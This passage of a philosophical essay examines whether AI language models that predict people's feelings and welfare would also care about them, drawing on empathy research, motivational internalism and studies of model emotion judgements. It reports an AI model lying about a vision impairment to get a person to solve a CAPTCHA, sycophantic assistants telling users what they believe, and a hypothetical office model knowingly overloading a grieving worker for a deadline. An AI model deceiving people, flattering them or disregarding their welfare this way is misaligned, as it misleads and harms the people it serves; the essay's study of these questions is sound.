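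A high score would have shown just as little. A developer could probably train a model to answer like a warm-hearted student and score 45 or more, without anyone knowing whether it had feelings or whether they had changed. Williams and Rosman write that language models "lack genuine emotional experiences", which may be true, but they assumed this without testing it.

### Average opinion and the person in question

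A model that agrees with the majority more often than individual people do does not necessarily understand emotions better than they do. Suppose 20 people read about Amy, and 14 say she is disappointed while six say she is frustrated. Then 70 per cent of the people agree with the majority of the others, while a model that answers "disappointed" always agrees with the majority. But if Amy is a real person and is frustrated, the model is wrong and the six people are right.

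Gandhi and colleagues measured agreement, but could not check anyone's actual feelings because they had invented Amy. They also compared the spread of 20 answers from each model with the spread of people's answers, and found that the models did better than chance. Matching the spread shows that a model captures disagreement among observers as well as the most common view, but the comparison still measures opinions about Amy. The test that Williams and Rosman used has the same limitation, because its answers come from a manual.

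To measure accuracy, researchers could ask recently bereaved people how they feel and how they are coping, then ask a model and a close friend of each person to predict the answers. Suppose seven out of ten want lighter work and three want to keep busy. A model that recommends lighter work for everyone will be wrong about those three, but it will seem wise to observers who also assume that grieving people want lighter work. To show that it can predict what Ruth wants, and not just what bereaved employees usually want, the model would have to be right more often than this when given information about each person, such as how Ruth spent the week after her father's funeral.

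A model that predicted every answer correctly could still misjudge how well people are doing. Ruth may also say on a questionnaire that she is fine when she is not. And if welfare consists partly in fulfilled desires or in goods such as friendship, her rating of her mood this month leaves some of it out. Self-reports are still a better standard than observers' opinions about an imaginary person, because they at least come from the person whose life is being judged.

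### Blame for what nobody could know

A model can predict feelings well and still misjudge harm. Mary acted reasonably when she bought the mouldy crisps, because she could not see into the can. Yet GPT-4o's answers implied that most characters like her had acted unreasonably, and GPT-5's answers implied the same less often. If Mary then served the crisps to a friend and the friend became ill, a model that made this mistake would blame her for an accident, and its verdict would resemble those of the autistic adults in Moran and Young's study.

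Another possible explanation is that the question is ambiguous. "Was that reasonable?" could mean "Was it sensible for Mary, given what she knew?" or "Was it a good idea, given the mould?" A model that answers the second question may still judge blame correctly. A reminder that Mary was unaware of the mould could help by making the first meaning obvious. Researchers could test this by asking directly whether Mary deserves blame. Gu and colleagues report that people answered the three kinds of question more consistently than models did, which suggests that most people assumed the first meaning.

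Comparing models' verdicts with people's on familiar cases is a weak test of whether models judge harm well. People have discussed the runaway trolley so often that a model could reproduce the usual verdict from memory, as a prisoner might remember which acts other people call wrong. Two judges can also reach the same verdict while giving different weight to consequences and norms, as Anna and Ben do in the virus dilemma. The majority can also be wrong, and a model trained only on the writings of a society that accepted slavery might agree with nearly everyone in it that slavery was acceptable.

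A better test would change one fact about someone's welfare and keep the rest of the story the same. In the footballer's case, researchers could tell a model that the player's ankle pain is 4 out of 10, or 7, and ask whether the coach may send him back on. If the model's verdict changes where people's verdicts do, it is giving pain a similar weight. Researchers could then describe the injury without a number. If the model's verdict now differs from people's, its estimate of the pain is probably wrong. If its estimate matches theirs but it still approves a decision they would reject, it is weighing the pain differently, as Cardinale and Marsh's more psychopathic participants seemed to do with fear.

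### Feeling at second hand

A defender of shared feeling can accept all these results and still argue that they depend on feeling. Language models learn mostly from text written by people who have feelings. Someone who writes that she could not get out of bed for a month after her father died has recorded her grief, and a model that predicts Ruth's grief draws on many such records. On this view, the model is like the colour-blind man's instrument, which relies on a standard set by people who see colours.

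The objection is surely right in part, since nobody could predict grief without any evidence of how people grieve. But Joan also relies on evidence of what other people feel, as do the nurse who has never had a kidney stone and Danziger's patients, who learned about toothache from other people's descriptions. The objection shows that someone must have suffered for anyone to learn from text what suffering is like, but not that the judge must suffer, or must feel anything while judging.

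Having a feeling is also different from sharing one. The woman who could not get out of bed was describing her own grief, not an empathic response to someone else's. A model that predicts Ruth's feelings from such accounts depends indirectly on people having feelings, but not on their empathy. People who never shared one another's feelings could in principle supply the same information by keeping honest diaries.

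The objection is stronger for moral verdicts. Besides people's accounts of their own feelings, text contains their reactions to what happens to others, including pity for victims and anger at those who hurt them. A model's verdict that Ruth should not get the report may come from such reactions, and some of them may have come from shared feeling. If so, the model would be one more learner of norms that empathy helped to establish, which would support the cultural version of Kauppinen's explanatory claim. But the model's verdict would support Prinz equally well if most of the verdicts in the text came from anger that people had learned from their parents, and the text doesn't show which feelings produced them.

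Researchers could test how much each kind of writing contributes by training models on different selections of text. One model would learn from everything, and another from text that includes people's accounts of their own feelings but leaves out sympathetic reactions to others and moral comment. If both models predicted bereaved people's reports equally well, the sympathetic reactions would add little to knowing how someone feels. If the second model predicted the reports but judged harm differently, the omitted text would have contributed to the first model's judgements. Gandhi and colleagues ask what kinds of data a model needs for emotional reasoning but leave the question open. Selecting the text would be difficult because people rarely describe an event without hinting at what they think of it.

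An easier test is to look at suffering that people seldom put into words. The models that missed the flower on the suitcase may have failed because hardly anyone writes that an object on top of a suitcase is visible. Danziger's patients differed from other people in judging falls shown without sound or a visible face, but not in judging the dentist's drill. If models depend on written accounts of feeling, they should also do worst where such accounts are scarce. They might misjudge such a fall, or fail to infer that Sam is grieving for his mother as he sorts his timetables. If they improved when given gymnasts' descriptions of landing on a hip, or Sam's own account of his timetables, they would have lacked information that someone who had felt the pain or grief could put into words.

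## Whether an accurate predictor of welfare would also care

Suppose the office lets a language model assign the work and instructs it to get every report finished on time. The model correctly predicts that Ruth is grieving and that the long report would make her month harder. If asked, it would answer that giving her the report is wrong. It gives her the report anyway, because she writes the fastest. More accounts of grief would not change this, since the model already has all the information about Ruth it needs.

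We might conclude that the model judged the act wrong but did not care, or that it never judged the act wrong at all. The right conclusion depends on how closely judging is connected to being moved.

### Judging an act wrong and being moved

Motivational internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement always comes with some motive to act on it, though the motive may be weak. They allow that Joan can think it wrong not to ring Ruth and still not ring her, provided she has some inclination to do so. Externalists think someone can sincerely believe that an act is wrong and be completely indifferent to it. On their view, caring is an addition to the judgement that most people happen to have.

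One argument for internalism is that people's motives usually change when their moral judgements do. If Joan persuades the manager that it would be wrong to give Ruth the report, we expect him to become at least reluctant. If he hands it over as cheerfully as before, we doubt that she persuaded him. Externalists can explain this by supposing that most people want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. They can also point to a man who knows he ought to visit his sick mother but is too depressed to want to. Internalists may answer that their claim applies only to people whose minds are working normally.

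Internalism requires a moral judgement to come with a motive, but the motive need not be a feeling. If a motive is just a tendency to act, the office model would meet this requirement if it looked for another writer whenever it classed an assignment as wrong. That would not satisfy Prinz, who, as Denham explains in *Empathy and Moral Motivation*, thinks moral judgements motivate people because they contain emotions such as guilt and anger. On his view, a system without emotions could not make moral judgements or be motivated by them.

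The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio found some evidence that people need feeling to get from an assessment to a decision. *There Are No Machines of Loving Grace Without People* (MacCleery, 2026) describes Damasio's patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotion. Many could still weigh evidence and explain the trade-offs between their options, but they could not settle on one, or they chose badly. Damasio proposed that imagining an outcome normally produces a bodily signal, and that people compare these signals when they choose. This may be how human brains finish deliberating, but a computer can simply pick the option with the highest score. The office model had no trouble deciding, but it gave no weight to Ruth.

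### Whether concern needs shared feeling

Denham examines the hypothesis that people need empathy to be moved by their judgements about others' welfare. She leaves out moral rules that have little to do with welfare, such as dietary laws. The case for the hypothesis is that helping others often means giving something up, so indifference and self-interest will keep us from helping unless we have an equally strong motive to help. She suggests that in human beings this motive is concern that grows out of sharing the other person's feelings.

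Batson's experiments support part of this. He and his colleagues led some participants to empathise with a person in need and then removed the selfish reasons for helping. In some versions, nobody would know who had helped, or participants had a good excuse for refusing. In others, they would never learn whether their help had worked, or they could have an equally pleasant experience without helping. Participants led to empathise still helped more than the rest.

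In a 2001 experiment by Batson and Ahmad, participants played one round of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Participants knew that their partner had already betrayed them, so they could only lose by cooperating. Five per cent cooperated, compared with 45 per cent of those whom the researchers had led to empathise with their partner.

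These results are good evidence that concern can move people who have nothing to gain. They do not show that concern requires affective sharing, because asking someone to imagine another person's situation may increase both. Nichols thinks the two are separate and proposes a "concern mechanism". The thought that someone is in distress activates it, and it produces an emotion that motivates helping but need not resemble the other person's emotion. Part of his evidence is that children start to help others at 12 to 18 months, long before they can pass tests of false belief. This suggests that concern does not need a sophisticated theory of mind, but toddlers may still catch the distress of the person they help.

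Denham doubts that evolution would have produced a separate mechanism for concern when shared distress already gives people a motive to relieve it. She adds that sharing feelings appears before concern, both in children and in the evolution of the brain regions involved. But she also reports contrary evidence from Jean Decety, who found that psychopaths differ from other people mainly in the regions associated with concern, while those associated with sharing seem to respond normally.

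Denham rejects the claim that people must empathise each time they act for someone's sake. Her example is an overworked nurse who is too exhausted to feel anything for her patients but keeps looking after them because she is committed to their care. Denham leaves open whether the nurse could have become committed without having empathised earlier in life. In one study she cites, babies whose feelings were more closely in step with their mothers' in the first year showed more empathy at six and at sixteen. This correlation doesn't establish that the early closeness caused the later empathy, and it doesn't cover later conduct.

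Even if every caring person began by sharing feelings, something else might still be able to produce concern. On Nichols's account, Joan's calm inference that Ruth is suffering would serve as input to the concern mechanism. The office model makes the same inference but has no such mechanism, which means that its w in Joan's earlier sum is zero.

### The comparison with psychopaths

Some writers think a machine that predicted welfare accurately but felt nothing would be dangerous. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that only creatures with a central nervous system can feel pain, fear and love, or fully appreciate what their actions do to others. In his view, we know that murder is wrong because of how we feel when we think about what the victim went through. He argues that a machine might behave lovingly because it had calculated that this served its goals,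 but its behaviour would be "subject to change in a single processing cycle" if the calculation changed.

Stewart expects that machines will one day be able to tell from a friend's eyes and voice that she is in turmoil even though she says she is all right, as Joan does with "I'm fine". He still worries, because psychopaths are dangerous partly through their skill at displaying empathy. They win people's trust, then exploit them without regret. He quotes Montemayor and colleagues (2022), who think that AI's inability to experience empathy creates risks of manipulation "similar to the risks associated with psychopathological patients".

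One reply is that psychopaths combine a lack of concern with a strong interest in themselves. Stewart himself says that they imitate empathy "in pursuit of some selfish goal". A machine without feelings would lack concern, but that lack would not give it a wish for money or status. Its goals would depend on how people had trained and instructed it. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, add that a language model has no emotional machinery at all, rather than blunted machinery. They assume this rather than show it. But even if they are wrong, we may learn little about a system built differently from a human brain by studying what goes wrong in one.

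The reply is correct about psychopaths but removes less of the worry than it seems to. Stewart describes a case OpenAI reported in 2023, in which a model needed to solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out robots. It asked a person to solve the puzzle, and when he asked whether it was a robot, it said it had a vision impairment. Nothing suggests that the model wanted anything for itself, and the lie helped it complete its assigned task. The office model could likewise overload Ruth without being selfish, if its aim leaves out her welfare.

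### Aims set from outside

The obvious remedy is to give the system an aim that includes other people's welfare. According to Wise Attention, a group of scientists and Buddhist thinkers has proposed making compassion and care the overarching goal of every AI system. In the office example, somebody would choose a value for the model's w and instruct it to weigh Ruth's suffering against the deadline.

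But developers may set an aim that matches the one they want in familiar cases and differs from it in others. For example, they want a model to be helpful, but they cannot measure helpfulness directly, so they train the model to give replies that people prefer. Fabes and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Sharma and others in which five assistants trained this way all tended to tell users what they already believed. The researchers traced this partly to the training, because people sometimes preferred a convincing reply that agreed with them to an accurate one.

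Suppose Ruth tells such a model that she is fine and would love to write the report. The model may reply that this sounds like a wonderful idea, even though, if the manager had asked, it would have predicted that she is probably suffering. It has learned to give replies she will approve of, which are usually good for her, but this one is not.

Someone who cared about Ruth would be less likely to make this mistake. Concern for a person covers kinds of trouble that nobody listed in advance, such as the one missing from the staff handbook. This is a good reason to want an aim with the same scope as concern. But the flattering model failed because it had the wrong aim, which doesn't by itself show that the right aim must be felt. Felt concern can also go wrong, as when Batson's participants moved one patient ahead of others in greater need.

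Stewart also thinks human ethics is more reliable because evolution built it into our bodies, although he admits that people under stress tend to put themselves first. But a deployed model is more stable than a person in one respect. Fabes and colleagues explain that its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, normally stay the same however many people talk to it. The model computes each reply afresh from the text supplied, so a year of rudeness would not harden it the way it might harden a nurse.

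The model is much less stable in another respect, because the text it receives usually includes instructions from its operator. Fabes and colleagues describe an instruction file that forbids a companion model to name the user's feelings or offer comfort. Users find the result cold, although the model can still detect their distress. An operator could likewise make a considerate office model ruthless by editing a paragraph. Institutions can change people in a similar way, as Vetlesen thought the Nazi bureaucracy did, but more slowly.

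### Giving machines something to lose

Some researchers hope to make concern less dependent on instructions by building in something like affect. In 2019, Man and Damasio proposed making machines vulnerable by giving them a real or virtual body that they must keep within safe limits, as living things must regulate their temperature and blood sugar. According to Wyrick's *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), they hoped such machines would adapt, behave intelligently and perhaps respond with empathy.

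*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) considers what this would mean for a robot. A low battery could correspond to hunger, and an overheated motor to being too hot. But a robot vacuum cleaner already returns to its charger when its battery is low, and few people think it feels bad. Lim and Yalçin suggest sending such signals through a central unit, modelled on the insula, that would mark different kinds of trouble as bad and trigger a common response, such as a red light or slower movement.

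Lim and Yalçin do not think a fixed table of bad states and responses would amount to feeling. They compare it to a theme-park castle, which has towers but was not built the way a real castle is, and suggest that a robot might have to acquire its emotions as infants do. In 2015, Lim and Okuno built a simple robot along these lines. It had an artificial insula, could mirror people's expressions, and learned from caregivers who expressed praise, prohibition or comfort. Lim and Yalçin call it a basic version and say that fuller emotional development would need far more learning.

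Vulnerability gives a machine a reason to protect itself, but not a reason to protect Ruth. If the machine also came to share Ruth's distress, it might escape that distress as Paul does, when he eats lunch in another room. Lim and Yalçin warn that a robot able to suffer might try to remove the causes of its pain, possibly including the people who come to it for empathy. The proposal could therefore give the machine the self-interest it lacked in the comparison with psychopaths. Lim and Yalçin also ask whether it would be wrong to build such a robot, since it could be hurt.

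### Frog, Toad and the number nine

Another idea is to have a system represent its own trouble and someone else's in the same way. Wyrick looked for such representations in small networks trained on a game with two characters, Frog and Toad. Both lose energy as they travel, especially over rough ground, and cannot move once it runs out. Because they must stay within the same 32 spaces of ground, neither gets far without the other. On each turn, Frog can hop, jump, leap or help Toad, and helping uses energy. The networks learned from about six million positions to predict the move that Wyrick's program had marked as best for Frog, but did not play the game themselves.

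Loss of energy stood for distress. Wyrick measured how active each unit in a network was when neither character was in distress, and how much this rose when Frog was and when Toad was. The unit's score was

mirror score = min(rise for Frog, rise for Toad)

Because the score is the smaller of the two rises, a unit that responds to only one character scores low. One network had two layers of 17 units and predicted 92 per cent of moves correctly. Four units in its first layer were clearly mirror-like. The most responsive of these was at least 14 times as active when either character was in distress as when neither was, and 47 times as active when both were.

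Wyrick then followed the strongest connections from these units. They led mainly to leaping, which carries Frog past rough ground and saves his energy. Two paths led to helping. One started from units that distinguish Toad's distress from Frog's and used no mirror-like units, while the other combined both types of unit. Wyrick calls the combined path a "functional basis for affective empathy".

If these paths work as Wyrick describes, Frog looked after himself when the signal did not distinguish his trouble from Toad's, as people do when they feel personal distress. A signal that the trouble was Toad's could lead him to help without any mirroring.

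But the evidence for this is thin. The game coded distress as the number 9 for both characters, so a unit could have looked mirror-like just because it detected a 9. Wyrick also inferred the paths from the strength of the connections in one network, without switching units off to see whether helping stopped. Carrillo's team ran a comparable test in rats by silencing the cingulate. In the training run that Wyrick plots, the mirror-like pattern was strongest early and weakened as the predictions improved, which suggests that accurate prediction did not require much of it.

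The study also doesn't show that any network cared about Toad. Wyrick's program had marked helping as the right answer in some positions, and helping also benefited Frog, who could not go on alone. Wyrick says that similar patterns appeared in later experiments with transformers, the kind of network used in language models, and hopes that they could provide a basis for ethical behaviour in larger systems. But a unit that responds to both characters' trouble could just as easily help a system exploit that trouble.

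### Function and feeling

In a language model, the comparable question is whether one internal pattern represents grief both when the model reads about Ruth and when it produces its own side of a conversation. To answer it, researchers have to find a pattern that occurs in both cases, then strengthen or weaken it and see what changes. If weakening it made the office model worse at recognising Ruth's grief and also less likely to give the report to someone else, the pattern would serve some of the functions that shared feeling is supposed to serve in people.

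Finding that a model represents grief in the same way for itself and others would tell us how it functions, but would not show that it felt grief. A system that learns to continue any text would benefit from using one representation of grief for every speaker, because the widow's lines, the doctor's lines and its own all draw on the same facts about how grieving people talk. We would therefore expect a shared pattern whether or not the system feels anything. The opposite result would be just as inconclusive, since a model with separate patterns for itself and others might still have feelings of its own without sharing those of others.

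Studies of empathic robots and animated characters reveal even less about what happens inside them, because most measure how users respond. Lim and Yalçin describe a virtual counsellor by Lisetti and colleagues that adapted its words and expressions to the user. Participants strongly preferred it to a neutral or text-based version. People who played a game against a character called MAX found its unemotional version the most irritating, but they also thought it odd when MAX cheered because they had won. Such results could help designers, but they could also help someone who wants to deceive users.

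The psychologists Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger report in the Social Science Research Institute's *Q&A* of October 2026 that people rated AI's empathic replies higher than human ones, but more often chose to receive empathy from a human. These findings do not settle whether a machine can care, because they measure how good the replies seem to people and whom people want empathy from.

### Crockett's argument about compassion

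In *What AI Can't Know*, a December 2026 essay, the psychologist M. J. Crockett argues that the attempt to build in compassion misunderstands what compassion is. Compassion cannot be programmed, Crockett says, because ethical wisdom belongs to bodies and relationships, and people pass it on in each other's company. Crockett describes lying in the grass with their Buddhist teacher, Joan Halifax, a few days before Halifax had heart surgery. "You can't lie in the grass with a chatbot", Crockett writes, even if a company one day builds a digital copy of Halifax.

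Crockett grants that a Buddhist AI would have attractions, since it could quote any scripture at any hour and would have none of the bodily temptations that make it hard for people to be good. But Buddhist teachers often answer a question about goodness with another question or a riddle, and Crockett learned from them to stop expecting perfectly right answers. If that is the lesson, a system that gives a good answer every time may teach its users to expect such answers.

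Crockett also doubts the evidence that machines have human abilities. Ross (2026), in *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines*, reports a talk in which Crockett complained that computerised tasks remove people's circumstances, identities and bodies. A typical study of generosity gives someone $10 and asks whether they will share it with an anonymous stranger. This captures a "narrow sliver" of generosity, so a model that matches people's choices has matched only that part of it. The complaint also applies to stick figures spinning lottery wheels and to most tests that language models have passed.

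Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he holds that an ethical dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, not just for anyone in a similar situation. If Joan has to choose between sitting with Ruth and going to her own son's concert, a correct general answer does not relieve her of the choice, because she is the one who has to let somebody down.

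The best answer to Crockett is that an account of how people acquire compassion does not show what else could serve the same function. *Not just for therapy chatbots* cites a review that found five components in definitions of compassion: recognising suffering, understanding that everyone suffers, emotional resonance, tolerating uncomfortable feelings, and being motivated to relieve the suffering. The paper concludes that the definitions agree on recognising suffering and wishing to relieve it. If these two components are the core of compassion, a system could have most of that core by detecting Ruth's distress and reliably acting to reduce it, including in situations that its developers had not foreseen. Whether the system would also wish to relieve her distress depends on whether wishing requires feeling, which is part of the earlier dispute about motives.

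A defender of Crockett can say that this core leaves out too much. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher would probably agree, because in *Compassion* he describes compassion as a pattern of bodily, cognitive, emotional, relational and motivational factors that affect one another. But such a pattern can be more or less complete. The exhausted nurse has temporarily lost the emotional part, yet we would hesitate to say that she has no compassion left.

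Having a body also gives people less access to one another's experience than the scene under the aspens suggests. Joan could lie in the grass with Ruth all afternoon and still have to work out how Ruth was. Crockett (2015), in *Could Thinking Machines Bridge The Empathy Gap?*, wrote that even the most empathetic people cannot know what it is like to be someone else, and that the pangs we feel for others are "mere simulations".

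The relational part of the argument is harder to answer. A phone call does Ruth good partly because Joan is the one who rings, when she could have spent the evening resting. No system could provide that by calling Ruth itself, however well it understood grief. But a system could predict that Ruth would rather hear from Joan, and if its developers had succeeded in making it serve Ruth's welfare, it would tell Joan to ring.
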